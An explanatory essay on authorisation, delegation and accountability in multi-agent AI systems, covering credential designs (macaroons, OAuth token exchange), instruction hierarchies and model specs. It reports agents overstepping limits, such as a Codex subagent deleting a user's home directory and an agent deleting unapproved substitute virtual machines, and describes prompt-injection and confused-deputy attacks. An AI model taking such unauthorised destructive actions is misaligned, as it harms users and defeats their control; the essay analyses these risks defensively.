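# Authorisation and responsibility for the actions of agents inside multi-agent AI systems

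## What has to be settled inside a system of agents

An AI agent is a language model, together with the software around it, that plans a task, acts through tools such as a command line or a payments interface, and observes the results before choosing the next step. A multi-agent system puts several agents to work on one job. Often an orchestrator splits the job into parts and assigns them to subagents. The principal is the person or organisation that all the agents act for and get their authority from. A handoff is the message one agent uses to pass work to another. Delegation means passing on a task together with some of the authority needed to do it.

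When a multi-agent system pays a bill or deletes a file, people may want to know which agent did it, whether that agent had permission, why it acted as it did, and who is responsible for the result. People can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to all four. An incident in July 2026 shows how the questions differ.

### The July 2026 deletion

On 10 July 2026 Matt Shumer, an AI investor and startup founder, asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to clean up files on his Mac, and lost most of the files in his home directory. *MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark study of whether a user's limits still hold after work is delegated, describes the request as one to clean up a single project directory. Codex was running GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultra mode, which makes heavy use of subagents (Willison, 2026, *Moonlight & Mayhem*). According to the AI Incident Database's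 *Incident 1671*, a review subagent reportedly expanded the `$HOME` variable incorrectly and ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`. That command permanently deletes a directory and everything in it, without moving anything to the Trash. Shumer killed the process after it had already deleted many of his files.

On the command line, `$HOME` stands for the path of the user's home directory. Thibault Sottiaux, the engineering lead for Codex, explained how the model came to delete this directory in a post of 16 July, reproduced in Willison (2026). In the handful of reports OpenAI had investigated, the model most commonly tried to point `$HOME` at a temporary directory and then deleted `$HOME` itself by an "honest mistake". Presumably the new value had not taken effect where the deletion ran, so `$HOME` still referred to the real directory, but the post doesn't explain that step. This usually happened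 with full-access mode on, no sandbox (limits the operating system enforces on what the agent's commands can access) and no auto review, a check that rejects high-risk actions.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that, by default, Codex can write only inside the active workspace and asks for approval before it edits files elsewhere. Ticong (2026) reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* that Shumer acknowledged using full-access mode, so he knew these restrictions were off. Xu and colleagues nevertheless write that OpenAI traced the deletion to full filesystem access "that the user's request had never authorized".

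These two accounts probably don't contradict each other, because one concerns a setting and the other a request. Sottiaux's fuller statement, in Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026), deals with modes and safeguards, not with what the request covered, so the phrase about authorisation seems to be Xu and colleagues' own interpretation. That interpretation is defensible but needs an argument to support it.

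### What the subagent's identity leaves open

Authentication means establishing who or what is making a request. It would be flawless if the logs from Shumer's machine were perfect and every command carried an unforgeable signature of the subagent that issued it. Someone reading those logs could confirm that the review subagent ran the deletion, rather than an intruder or another agent, but could not tell whether the deletion was permitted.

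Authorisation means deciding whether an action is permitted, and on whose authority. The computer allowed the command, but *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a pre-draft by Bucci and Lu from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, distinguishes what a system is technically able to do (its capability) from what it has a legitimate right to do (its authority). Full-access mode extended the subagent's capability to the whole home directory and beyond, while the request, as Xu and colleagues describe it, gave it authority over one project directory. Human delegates also have professional norms, and know that having access to something does not entitle them to do whatever they like with it. Bucci and Lu argue that automated systems keep capability and authority separate only through explicit design, such as access controls and checks at the point of action, and that systems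 without these controls act to the limits of their capability.

Switching on full access arguably grants an agent some authority. A user who turns off the approval prompts wants the agent to work without asking, and it would be odd to call every later write outside the workspace unauthorised. But the setting covers all tasks, so it reveals very little about the purpose of any one of them. Someone who asks an agent to tidy a project folder is not agreeing to lose their photographs. OpenAI did not use the setting to excuse the agent's behaviour either. Sottiaux wrote that this was "not how we want the system to behave", even with the safeguards off.

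A case from OpenAI's own testing shows this more clearly, because the user had expressly approved a deletion. Ticong takes it from the GPT-5.6 system card, the developer's published account of the model's behaviour and risks. The user agreed to the removal of three named virtual machines. When the agent couldn't find them, it picked three others without asking, stopped the processes running on them and force-deleted coding workspaces. An approval to delete covers particular things, but a check only of whether the agent may delete virtual machines would have passed all three substitutes. According to the same card, the model could come to assume that an action was permitted unless someone had explicitly prohibited it, which is the reverse of the normal rule for delegated authority.

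Another question is why the agent acted. Calling the deletion an "honest mistake" at least partly answers this, because it means the deletion served no aim of the model's. It has no bearing on whether the deletion was permitted. Shumer's subagent apparently acted on the wrong target by accident, while the agent with the virtual machines knowingly substituted other targets, and both went beyond what the user had approved.

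The same visible act can also have different causes. Ticong reports that a subagent also began deleting the home directory of a second user, the developer Joey Kudish. By his account, Codex finished the task correctly and then started a clean-up he had not requested, and the subagent received an incorrect or incomplete path in the handoff. If so, the subagent deleted what it was told to delete, and the error occurred earlier. In Shumer's case, the subagent itself seems to have expanded the variable wrongly. An engineer would address Kudish's case by checking the paths that agents pass to one another, and Shumer's by checking what a variable resolves to before a deletion runs. Kudish's account is one user's reconstruction, posted on X, and is weak evidence of what happened in that run, but it does show that identifying the agent that carried out a deletion explains little about why it happened.

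The cause may also lie outside the agents' decisions. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports, citing OpenAI's system card, that destructive behaviour gets worse when a person has written a system prompt telling the model to be especially persistent. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a similar loss with Anthropic's model Claude. The surrounding safety software had switched the session to a different model, Opus 4.8, before the collision of variables that caused the deletion, and the switch may have contributed.

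The everyday word "responsibility" blurs the further question of who answers for the lost files. Causal responsibility is the extent to which an agent's action brought about an outcome, and the review subagent has much of it here. Accountability is the duty of an identified party to explain an action and bear its consequences, and liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. A subagent can produce text that looks like an explanation, but it has no money or reputation to lose, so in practice accountability has to rest with a person or an organisation.

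The two main candidates are Shumer, who deployed the system and ran it with full access, and OpenAI, which built both the model and the software around it. Xu and colleagues point out that OpenAI had warned in the system card, two weeks before the deletion, that Sol could go beyond the user's intent and take destructive actions that a task did not call for. The warning gave users notice of the risk, but it also shows that OpenAI knew of the risk when it released the model.

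OpenAI took some of the steps that accountability involves. By Shumer's account, its president, Greg Brockman, contacted him and offered help. Sottiaux gave an explanation and promised a detailed post-mortem. Renascence's *openai fixes codex bug that deleted user files without consent*, a secondhand briefing that draws on The Decoder, reports that OpenAI later made Codex's deletion commands verify their target first and closed a pathway that could turn on full-access mode unintentionally. If this is right, some users had full access without choosing it, and they are harder to blame than Shumer, who knowingly used that mode. None of this establishes liability, which depends on law and contract.

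### A batch of vendor payments

Most delegated work is more routine than this, but it raises the same questions. The following example adapts a task from Xu and colleagues' benchmark by dividing the work among named agents. A user on a company's finance team asks a system to check the pending vendor payments and draft a batch, but to issue nothing until the user approves. An orchestrator assigns parts of the task to three other agents. A records agent fetches the payment queue, the purchase orders and the receiving records (the evidence that the goods arrived). A checking agent compares them and looks for anomalies. A payments agent drafts the batch.

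Xu and colleagues write such a request as a pair, *u* = (*g*, *B*). The goal *g* is the work the user wants done. The boundary *B* = (*F*, *S*, *κ*) holds what the user has kept back:

- *F* is the set of reserved actions, meaning actions the user has withheld or made subject to later approval. Here it includes issuing a vendor payment and posting to the general ledger.
- *S* is the sensitive information with its permitted audience. The payment queue and purchase orders may go to the internal finance team and to nobody else.
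- *κ* is the limit in plain language: validate and prepare only, and issue nothing until the user approves.

Xu and colleagues deliberately designed their tasks so that the system has tools for making payments as well as for drafting them, which means it can do more than it is authorised to do. The pressure to overstep comes from the ordinary tendency to finish a workflow, as the tasks include no attacker or malicious instruction.

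Suppose the payments agent issues a payment that nobody approved. The log shows at once which agent acted. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, an action has valid authority only if that authority traces to the user's request, so an investigator has to go back through the handoffs to find out whether the agent had permission. Delegation may copy authority or narrow it (called attenuation), but may not create it, widen it or activate it early. Neither a completed check nor agreement among the agents that the batch looks ready counts as approval. If the orchestrator wrote "process the batch" in its handoff, the payments agent may have had good reason to treat the payment as permitted, but it still lacked permission because the orchestrator could not pass on authority the user had withheld.

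That careless handoff may have caused the payment. Or the checking agent may have reported the invoices as "cleared", which the payments agent took as the user's consent. Or the payments agent may have been clearly told the limit and paid anyway. The payment looks the same in each case, so telling them apart requires the trace, the ordered record of a run's inputs, messages, tool calls and results.

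Authorised actions can also cause harm. Suppose the checking agent misses a forged invoice, the user approves the batch in good faith, and the payments agent pays a fraudster. Every payment was authorised. Bucci and Lu hold that a system which only analyses or recommends exercises no authority, and that authority comes into play when a component commits resources or changes the state of things. By that standard the checking agent exercised no authority, although its error did more to cause the loss than anything the payments agent did. Neither the permissions nor the causes of the loss are enough on their own to settle whether the company should assign responsibility to the employee who approved the batch, its own managers who relied on the system, or the software supplier.

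In a system with several agents, the agents restate the user's authority at every handoff in words the user did not write, and a condition can be lost. In Xu and colleagues' tests, agents under a three-level hierarchy took reserved actions in 19.8% of tasks, compared with 1% or less for a single agent. No single agent holds the whole record, either. The payments agent, for example, may have only its own instructions and tool calls, and may never have received the message that said to withhold the payment.

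## How permission is granted and passed from agent to agent

When a program sends a request to a company's payments service, the service accepts or refuses it largely based on the credential that comes with it. The service has no access to the conversation in which a finance employee said to hold the vendor payments. Many credentials are bearer tokens, strings of characters that work for whoever presents them, much as a cinema ticket does. The tokens an agent holds therefore largely determine what it can do, and whoever builds a multi-agent system has to decide which tokens each agent gets.

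### Three ways to equip an agent

The easiest way to grant an agent permission is to let it work inside the employee's own login session. The payments agent then has all of her permissions, including those to issue payments and post to the general ledger, and others unrelated to vendors. Kalyanasundaram (2026), in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, points out that nobody can then distinguish the agent's actions from the user's in any log, or give the agent less access than the person who launched it. If the agent issues a payment without approval, the log shows that the employee made it.

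A service account is a standing identity that belongs to software, usually with a fixed password or key. It keeps the agent's actions separate from the employee's. An administrator can limit the account to the permissions the agent needs, but administrators often grant more. Kalyanasundaram, who works for the identity vendor WSO2 and so has a commercial interest in the problem, cites an industry report's finding that non-human identities outnumber human ones by roughly 144 to 1 and that the overwhelming majority of the non-human ones have more privilege than they need.

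Service accounts also tend to have no owner and no expiry date. The log shows that the account paid a vendor, but not on whose behalf. If the orchestrator and its subagents share the account, the log also doesn't show which of them acted. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines the entity to which a computer system grants authorisations as "the unit of accountability"; when agents share an account, that unit is the whole group.

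A company can instead issue a credential for the task. It might name both the employee and the payments agent, allow the agent to draft one batch, and expire within the hour. Any service that accepts the credential and logs both names then has a record of who delegated the task and who acted. The scope is hard to choose, because a credential that is too broad is little better than a service account, while one that is too narrow stops the agent partway through the job. Kalyanasundaram suggests compromises such as allowing write access only during the month-end close, or requiring human sign-off before a high-risk action.

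### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Half a century ago, Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, that every program and user should work with the fewest privileges the job requires. The case for task credentials rests on this principle. In the vendor-payment task, the records agent needs only to read the files it fetches, the checking agent to read the copies it receives, and the payments agent to create a draft. Since the employee has reserved the payment itself, no agent should have permission to issue it until she approves.

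Companies may want a less strict arrangement, because it is convenient to give the payments agent a permanent right to pay approved batches. An O'Reilly article describes a similar division, in which a payer asks a bookkeeper agent for a payment, the bookkeeper asks a banking agent, and only the banking agent has authority at the bank. This keeps a dangerous permission in one place, but the other agents can still get payments made by asking.

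Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, describes how a compiler's permissions led to the loss of billing data at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators gave it permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system checked only that the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

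Hardy considers and rejects the obvious fixes. The compiler couldn't refuse all writes outside the user's directory, because users had good reasons to write elsewhere. It also couldn't refuse all writes to its own directory, because somebody might have legitimate access to it. A list of forbidden files would need updating whenever anyone added a sensitive one. He traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own licence. The compiler had no way to specify which authority it was using for a particular write.

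The payments agent can end up in the same position. Suppose the checking agent, which has no permission to make payments, writes to it: "Invoice 88 cleared, release it." The payments agent pays with its own credential, and the bank accepts the payment because that agent is allowed to make payments. The checking agent has in effect obtained a payment without permission.

An attacker can exploit the access a user has given an agent. Kalyanasundaram reports that in May 2025 security researchers used a malicious issue, a public post on the code-hosting site GitHub, to hijack an AI assistant and extract data from a user's private repositories. The attacker needs no access to the repositories, because the assistant already has it.

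Hardy proposes combining the request and the permission in one object. The user gives the compiler an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and authorises writing to it. Security engineers call this token a capability, which is a different sense of the word from what a system is technically able to do. Under this scheme, the checking agent would have to attach a token for paying invoice 88, which it doesn't have. The scheme fails if the payments agent can still use a standing permission of its own. Hardy warns that some systems that added capabilities to their older mechanisms got more of the drawbacks of both than the benefits.

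### Narrowing a credential at each handoff

If requests must carry their own authority, the orchestrator needs a way to pass part of its authority to the payments agent. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token, the macaroon, designed for this kind of sharing between cloud services. Any holder of a macaroon can add restrictions, called caveats, without contacting the service that issued it.

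The method relies on HMAC, a function that takes a secret key and a message and produces a short signature. Without the key nobody can produce the right signature, and nobody can feasibly recover the key from the signature. Each signature in a macaroon becomes the key for the next:

*sig*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *id*)

*sig*ᵢ = HMAC(*sig*ᵢ₋₁, *caveat*ᵢ)

For the vendor payments, the steps might run as follows.

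1. The payments service creates a public identifier *id* and computes *sig*₀ from *K*, a secret key that never leaves the service. It gives *id* and *sig*₀ to the employee's software.
2. That software adds *caveat*₁, "operation is read or draft", and computes *sig*₁ with *sig*₀ as the key. It gives the orchestrator *id*, *caveat*₁ and *sig*₁, but keeps *sig*₀ back.
3. The orchestrator adds *caveat*₂, "batch is 1047", and computes *sig*₂ with *sig*₁ as the key. It gives the payments agent *id*, both caveats and *sig*₂.
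4. The payments agent sends all of this with its request. The service recomputes the chain from *K*, compares the result with *sig*₂, and checks that the request satisfies both caveats.

The payments agent can add a restriction because this requires only the latest signature, *sig*₂, which it has. It can use *sig*₂ as the key for a third caveat and pass the result to a helper. It cannot remove a restriction because that requires an earlier signature. To drop *caveat*₂, it would have to present *sig*₁, which it cannot compute from *sig*₂. To drop *caveat*₁ and keep *caveat*₂, it would need HMAC(*sig*₀, *caveat*₂), which it cannot compute without *sig*₀.

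Editing *caveat*₁ to include "issue" also fails, because the recomputed chain no longer matches. Adding the caveat "operation is issue" grants no further permission, because every caveat must hold and no operation satisfies both this one and *caveat*₁.

The mathematics prevents agents from removing a restriction, but it doesn't force them to add one. If a careless orchestrator forwards *sig*₁ unchanged, the payments agent can work on every batch. Anyone who finds an earlier signature in a log or message can also use the wider permission it carries.

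Macaroons can also require proof from a third party, which suits the employee's condition that nothing goes out until she approves. A separate token might allow payment of batch 1047 only if the company's approval service confirms her consent. The caveat that sets this condition contains a fresh key in two encrypted copies, one for the approval service and one for the payments service. The approval service uses the key to sign a confirmation, itself a macaroon, which may be valid only for seconds. The payments service decrypts its own copy of the key and checks the signature. Because the condition is in the token, it still applies if an agent drops it from the wording of a handoff.

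Only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it, because verification requires *K*. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and outline a version with public keys.

### Exchanging one token for another

Many companies already use OAuth 2.0, the protocol that lets a user allow a calendar app to read their flight bookings. When the user agrees, an authorisation server issues the app an access token, which the airline's service accepts. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones and colleagues, 2020), a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), extends the protocol so that a program can trade one token for another. An agent that uses token exchange has to go back to the server for a narrower token, whereas the holder of a macaroon can narrow it alone.

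The payments agent sends the server a subject token, which represents the employee, and can add an actor token, which represents the agent. It also names the target service and the permissions it is requesting there. If it sends no actor token, the result is impersonation, because a service that receives the new token cannot distinguish the agent from the employee. The log then shows only her name, as it would with a borrowed login, even if the token grants few permissions and lasts only a minute.

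If the agent sends both tokens, the server may issue one that records the delegation in an `act` (actor) claim. In simplified form it might read:

```
{
  "sub": "finance-employee",
  "scope": "draft-batch",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payments-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
  }
}
```

The employee is the subject and the payments agent is the current actor. The orchestrator, which held the previous token, is nested one level deeper, and each further exchange can add another level. A related claim, `may_act`, identifies a party that may become the actor, so the server can refuse an exchange by a different agent.

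Under the standard, a service that receives this token must base its decision only on the top-level claims and the current actor. Jones and colleagues call the earlier actors "informational only". The payments service may therefore refuse the request because the payments agent has no right to draft batches, but not because an agent earlier in the chain is untrusted.

This caution makes some sense, because the standard requires the server to validate the subject token and the actor token but does not require them to come from the same job. A history that might include an actor from an unrelated job is a poor basis for releasing money. But the caution also means that the nested names help mainly with investigations after the event.

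Kalyanasundaram treats token exchange as the means of narrowing authority along a chain of agents. The standard allows the new token to be narrower but does not require it, so the server's policy has to forbid any widening. Macaroons prevent widening through their signatures.

Two current IETF drafts try to improve the record of the chain. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) define six ways to preserve and validate the path across successive exchanges that differ in how much they disclose. In an April version of the draft, they objected that token exchange does not define how to do either. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a consistent way to write the `act` claim in several token formats and to state what type of entity the actor is.

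Both drafts are intended to become standards, but they are individual submissions and carry no IETF endorsement. Internet-Drafts also lapse after about six months unless renewed. McGuinness's version of 30 April expires on 1 November 2026, and Prasad and colleagues' version of 15 June expires on 17 December.

### Authenticated delegation

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes how an outside service could check that an agent acts for a particular person and within limits that person set. The method builds on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that handles logins, and uses three tokens. The user's ID token is the same as in an ordinary login. An agent-ID token identifies the agent and may describe its abilities and limitations. The user signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two and can state what the agent may do,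 when the permission ends, and where a service can check whether the user has withdrawn it.

Writing the limits on what an agent may do is the harder problem. South and colleagues distinguish resource scoping, which lists the data and tools an agent may use, from task scoping, which lists the actions or workflows it may carry out. They recommend enforcing resource limits through machine-readable rules, because ordinary software can apply those rules even after someone has tricked the agent, and keeping plain-language limits as guidance. The user first writes down what the agent may do, a language model turns this into a formal policy, and the user then checks and corrects the policy.

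For the vendor payments, "read-only access to the payment queue" is easy to translate into an access rule. "Validate and prepare only" is harder, because it depends on whether the payments service has separate permissions for drafting and issuing payments. If it does, a rule can allow drafting and forbid issuing. If a single permission covers both, no list of resources can express what the employee asked for.

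South and colleagues extend the procedure to handoffs with an example of two agents. Alice, a project management agent, needs financial data from Bob, an accounting agent. She sends him the user's request and a description of her authorisations. Before acting, Bob replies with his interpretation of them in structured form, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset. The user or Alice approves this interpretation, and the system logs it.

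This would catch some misunderstandings early, though less reliably when Alice gives the approval, since one model may then endorse another's misreading. South and colleagues warn that users may also miss subtle errors in a long policy, and that frequent prompts lead them to grant permissions without proper review. They propose a design and leave it to later work to test how accurately models translate such limits.

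### Expiry, revocation and orphaned subagents

Suppose the employee notices a suspicious vendor and cancels the job while the agents are still working. If the agents' tokens last only a few minutes, the damage is limited even if nobody does anything more. The examples in the OAuth token exchange standard include a token that lasts one minute and others that last an hour, and macaroons can be valid for only seconds. Long tasks need renewals, however, and an agent that can renew its own token without anyone's consent has something close to a standing credential.

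Revocation withdraws a token before it expires, but it may not affect tokens already issued from it further down the chain. Jones and colleagues specify that an exchange creates no tight link between the old token and the new one, and leave it to each implementation whether revoking the old token also revokes the new one. Say the payments agent exchanges the orchestrator's token at 10:00 for one that lasts an hour. If the employee revokes the orchestrator's token at 10:05, the payments agent may still be able to use its own token until 11:00.

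Birgisson and colleagues list other methods besides short lifetimes. The service can require evidence that a token is fresh, or check an outside record such as a list of revoked tokens. The designer can also split authority across several credentials that the agent must collect again for each request, as with the approval service's confirmation. All of these methods add checks at the moment of action, and a check can fail because a network or server is down. Bucci and Lu hold that the system should then refuse the action. They also accept that a revocation may arrive while an action is under way, and say the rules should state in advance whether that action may finish.

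Stopping an orchestrator does not revoke the credentials it has handed out. If the orchestrator crashes, or the employee closes it, a subagent in a separate process may keep working with a valid token and no orchestrator to report to. Kalyanasundaram therefore argues that retiring an agent should also remove the identities and delegations of the subagents derived from it, since otherwise identities without an owner accumulate unnoticed.

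A simple cascade can remove too much access, though, because the checking agent may also be working on an audit for someone else. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system called VERA that avoids this by treating delegations as links in a graph. When a user revokes one link, the shared agent stays available as long as an independent path of authorisation remains valid. Cancelling the vendor payments would then leave the audit running.

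### What agent frameworks provide by default

Many developers build multi-agent systems on ready-made frameworks, so the frameworks' defaults matter. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, examined four widely used ones. Both authors work at VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling what agents may do, and so they have a commercial interest in finding the defaults inadequate. They assume that an attacker controls everything the model outputs, and ask whether the agent can still exceed the authority it received. They consider four threats:

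- a confused deputy, in which injected content leads an authorised agent to use its authority for the attacker;
- a stolen token that the attacker replays from elsewhere;
- an agent that injected content leads to acquire or use permissions beyond its task;
- a compromised subagent whose permissions are too broad.

The evidence for LangGraph comes from running a real workflow with a scripted agent in place of a model. The evidence for CrewAI and AutoGen comes from inspecting code, and the evidence for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, comes from reading its authorisation specification. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen prevented none of the four threats by default. MCP gave partial protection against stolen tokens, because each token worked only for a named server, but it had no mechanism for narrowing authority from one agent to the next.

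The finding about LangGraph is believable despite the commercial interest, because Dantuluri and Sundi cite a concurrent, independent audit by Mellafe Zuvic that reached the same conclusion about its defaults. However, none of the frameworks is presented as an authorisation system, so the result means that developers have to add these controls themselves, not that a particular number of deployed systems lack them. The ratings for MCP are less reliable because two of the paper's tables disagree. One lists partial key rotation and revocation but no audit trail, while the other lists a partial audit trail but no key rotation or revocation.

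Dantuluri and Sundi also built a broker, a program that stands between the agents and their tools. At each handoff it issues a narrower, short-lived token tied to the receiving agent's identity, and it checks every tool call without using a model. The broker blocked all four threats in their tests. In 2,000 simulated scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised subagent could reach 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when the agents shared one broad token. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds.

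The speed suggests that the check need not slow agents down. The drop from 8,100 actions to 1.5 is less informative than it looks, because a subagent whose token lists one or two actions can reach only those. Dantuluri and Sundi have not released the broker's code or tested it with a live model. They report that a stolen token still works for an attacker who can also present the victim's identity.

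### What a valid token cannot show

Dantuluri and Sundi write of the confused deputy, "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." By that description, a broker can stop the misuse only where it falls outside the token's scope. Suppose the employee approves batch 1047, and the payments agent receives a token to pay that batch's invoices, up to a total of £40,000, until five o'clock. A misleading message then prompts the agent to pay one invoice twice. If the total stays within the limit, the token is valid for both payments.

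More specific tokens can prevent this particular mistake. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user authorises a transaction by signing a mandate. The mandate is tied to the transaction's exact contents by a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the contents do. The paper proposes adding a credential that works only once and is issued only after the amount has been set aside against the agent's limits. The agent could then neither repeat a payment nor change the amount. But a token can be this specific only once somebody knows exactly what the transaction will be, and agents do much of their work, such as deciding which records to fetch, before that point.

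The O'Reilly article, whose author is developing his own token protocol, proposes that authorisation at that stage include the purpose, which is currently missing. In its example, reading a report to summarise it for the chief financial officer differs from reading the same report to send figures to an outside charting service, although the agent and the data may be the same. A stated purpose would help an auditor, and a service could refuse requests that plainly conflict with it. But if the stated purpose is "prepare vendor payments", somebody still has to judge whether that includes sending the supplier list to a charting service.

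The scope may also have been wrong from the start. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* observes that a model may choose the scope, while cryptography only prevents later agents from widening it. An orchestrator that misreads the employee's request may ask for a token that allows payment. If the server grants it, the payments agent can pay the vendors with a token that passes every check.

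## Whose instructions an agent should follow

A payments agent with a valid token still has to decide when to use it, and it can decide only from text. Its model may read the company's standing instructions, a handoff from the orchestrator, a note from the checking agent and a supplier's invoice as one stream of words. The handoff may be an order, while the note is a report that could be wrong. The invoice is data, even if it contains the line "pay immediately". Developers train their models to treat these texts differently, which adds a layer of permission inside the model.

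### The instruction hierarchy

The idea goes back to *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace and colleagues, 2024), which compares language models with operating systems. An operating system gives programs different privileges, and only code in "kernel mode" has free access to the whole machine. Wallace and colleagues observed that language models executed every instruction as if it were in kernel mode, so a stranger could reach private data and functions through text the model read. They proposed ranking the sources of instructions and training models to defer to the more privileged source when instructions conflict.

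The 2024 work was mainly meant to counter prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page. Database engineers dealt with a similar attack by no longer treating what users type as commands. A language model has no separate channel for commands, so it has to learn from examples how to tell them from other text. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the 2024 work trained GPT-3.5 on artificial conflicts between three levels of instruction, using example answers and then human feedback.

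Three levels are few for a multi-agent system, which may include the model's developer, the company that deploys it, an employee, an orchestrator, several subagents and the results of their tools. With *k* levels there are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs that can conflict, so three levels give three pairs and five levels give ten. The 2026 paper, which proposes a five-level version, reports that no published training method goes beyond three or four levels, tests every pair, or penalises serious violations more heavily than minor ones.

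### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave. Anthropic published the document on 21 January 2026 and uses it in training. The document defines a "principal" as anyone whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. There are three types of principal: Anthropic, operators (the companies and individuals who build on Claude) and users. Claude should trust them in roughly that order, though the ranking is not strict.

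A sender's type depends on its role in the conversation, so another AI can be a principal. When Claude orchestrates other copies of Claude, it is an operator or user for each subagent. The outputs the subagents return are information and have no authority over Claude. Claude should treat instructions inside tool results, documents and search results the same way. It also has no duty to obey an agent that isn't one of its principals, such as one representing the other side in a negotiation.

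Anthropic also says that if a user's message contains unverified text attributed to the operator, Claude should be wary of giving that text more than a user's level of trust. Claude can be less wary if the text is a request for more caution, since it would accept that from the user anyway. Operators can extend users' permissions only up to the operator's own level, much like the attenuation that macaroons enforce with signatures.

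OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company intends its models to behave. Its core is the Chain of Command, which OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a framework for deciding which instructions apply when they conflict. These instructions come from OpenAI, developers and users, who correspond to Anthropic's three types of principal.

The two documents differ more on what overrides the ranking. Anthropic lists hard constraints that no operator or user can lift, such as never helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. It also allows Claude to refuse unethical requests from Anthropic itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that an earlier revision of the spec had moved all of OpenAI's rules inside the Chain of Command, so that whoever holds the top level can change them. The difference matters little for a vendor payment, because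 no hard constraint covers it.

The companies are closer on how to handle incomplete instructions. OpenAI expects a model working as an agent to fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. Anthropic asks its model to look for the most plausible reading of what the principal wants, and to check with the principal when the ambiguity is genuine.

Anthropic gives an orchestrator a definite role over its subagents. Under OpenAI's ranking, an orchestrator would presumably have to derive its authority from the developer or user whose work it hands on. A tool result would have no authority of its own because it belongs to none of the three named sources. The ranking matters in practice because of how OpenAI's own tools work. *Multi-agent*, OpenAI's documentation for a test feature, describes a root agent that can create subagents, which can create their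 own, with no fixed limit on their number or the depth of the tree. All of them share the same model and available tools. If the root agent has a tool for issuing payments, so does every agent below it, and unless the developer adds a separate check, any restriction on their use of it depends on the wording of the handoffs.

### "The user has approved"

Suppose the payments agent receives the message "The user has approved batch 1047". Under Anthropic's rules, how much weight the agent should give this message depends on who sent it.

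If the checking agent tells the payments agent that an employee has approved a payment, the payments agent has no duty to act on the message, because the checking agent is a peer. The message is evidence that an approval may exist. The same holds if the checking agent reports the approval to the orchestrator, which should look for the employee's own message before it tells anyone to pay.

A message from the orchestrator is harder to judge, because the payments agent would normally do what the orchestrator tells it. But the employee kept the approval for herself, so the orchestrator can only report that she gave it. The rule on purported operator messages suggests that the payments agent should give this report no more trust than the orchestrator itself has, and the orchestrator has no authority to release payments. Extending a rule about users' messages to handoffs seems reasonable, but it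 is an interpretation. The rule also helps only if the payments agent knows that the employee kept the approval for herself. If an earlier handoff left that out, the message looks like a routine go-ahead.

If the payments agent gets a message that the employee wants the batch held, it can comply without proof, because holding a payment for an hour rarely does much damage.

The Chain of Command is of limited help here because ranking the sources of instructions can't establish whether the employee gave her approval. Her original instruction and her supposed approval have the same rank, since both would come from the user, and a real approval would replace the earlier hold. OpenAI's requirement that models control their real-world effects is more useful, because the batch can stay a draft while the agent checks, whereas a bank transfer is hard to recover. Under either company's rules, then,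 the agent should seek confirmation from the employee or from a system that records her decisions.

Even a real approval covers only particular things, as with the three virtual machines. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of teaching slides, also ties an approval to "one exact state". If the employee approves fourteen invoices and the records agent then adds another, she has not approved the new batch. The slides recommend rechecking the conditions at execution, which would catch the extra invoice.

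### Requests that nobody questions

An agent will ask for confirmation only if something about the request seems doubtful to it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, borrow the term "zone of indifference" from organisation theory, where it means the range of instructions that people carry out without deliberation or moral scrutiny once they accept someone's authority. In current AI systems, safety training and system instructions set the limits of this zone, and the model complies with any request that doesn't clearly violate them.

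Paying a supplier is well within a payments agent's normal work. Suppose the orchestrator tells a finance agent to "process the pending batch", and the finance agent tells the payments agent to "settle invoices 81 to 94". Both are ordinary business requests, and neither mentions that the employee reserved the payment.

Tomašev and colleagues argue that a wide zone of indifference becomes more dangerous as chains lengthen, because small mismatches of intent pass unchecked from agent to agent. Suppose, using an invented figure, that each handoff has a 5% chance of dropping the employee's condition. The condition then has a 0.95³, or about 86%, chance of surviving three handoffs and about a 60% chance of surviving ten. Results from the MASDRIFT tests were in the same direction, with far more reserved actions under a three-level hierarchy than with a single agent.

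A longer chain also has more agents that could notice the loss, which might help if they questioned doubtful requests, but agents don't question requests that fall within their zone of indifference. Agents that run on the same model may also miss the same things, in which case a second or third reader adds little.

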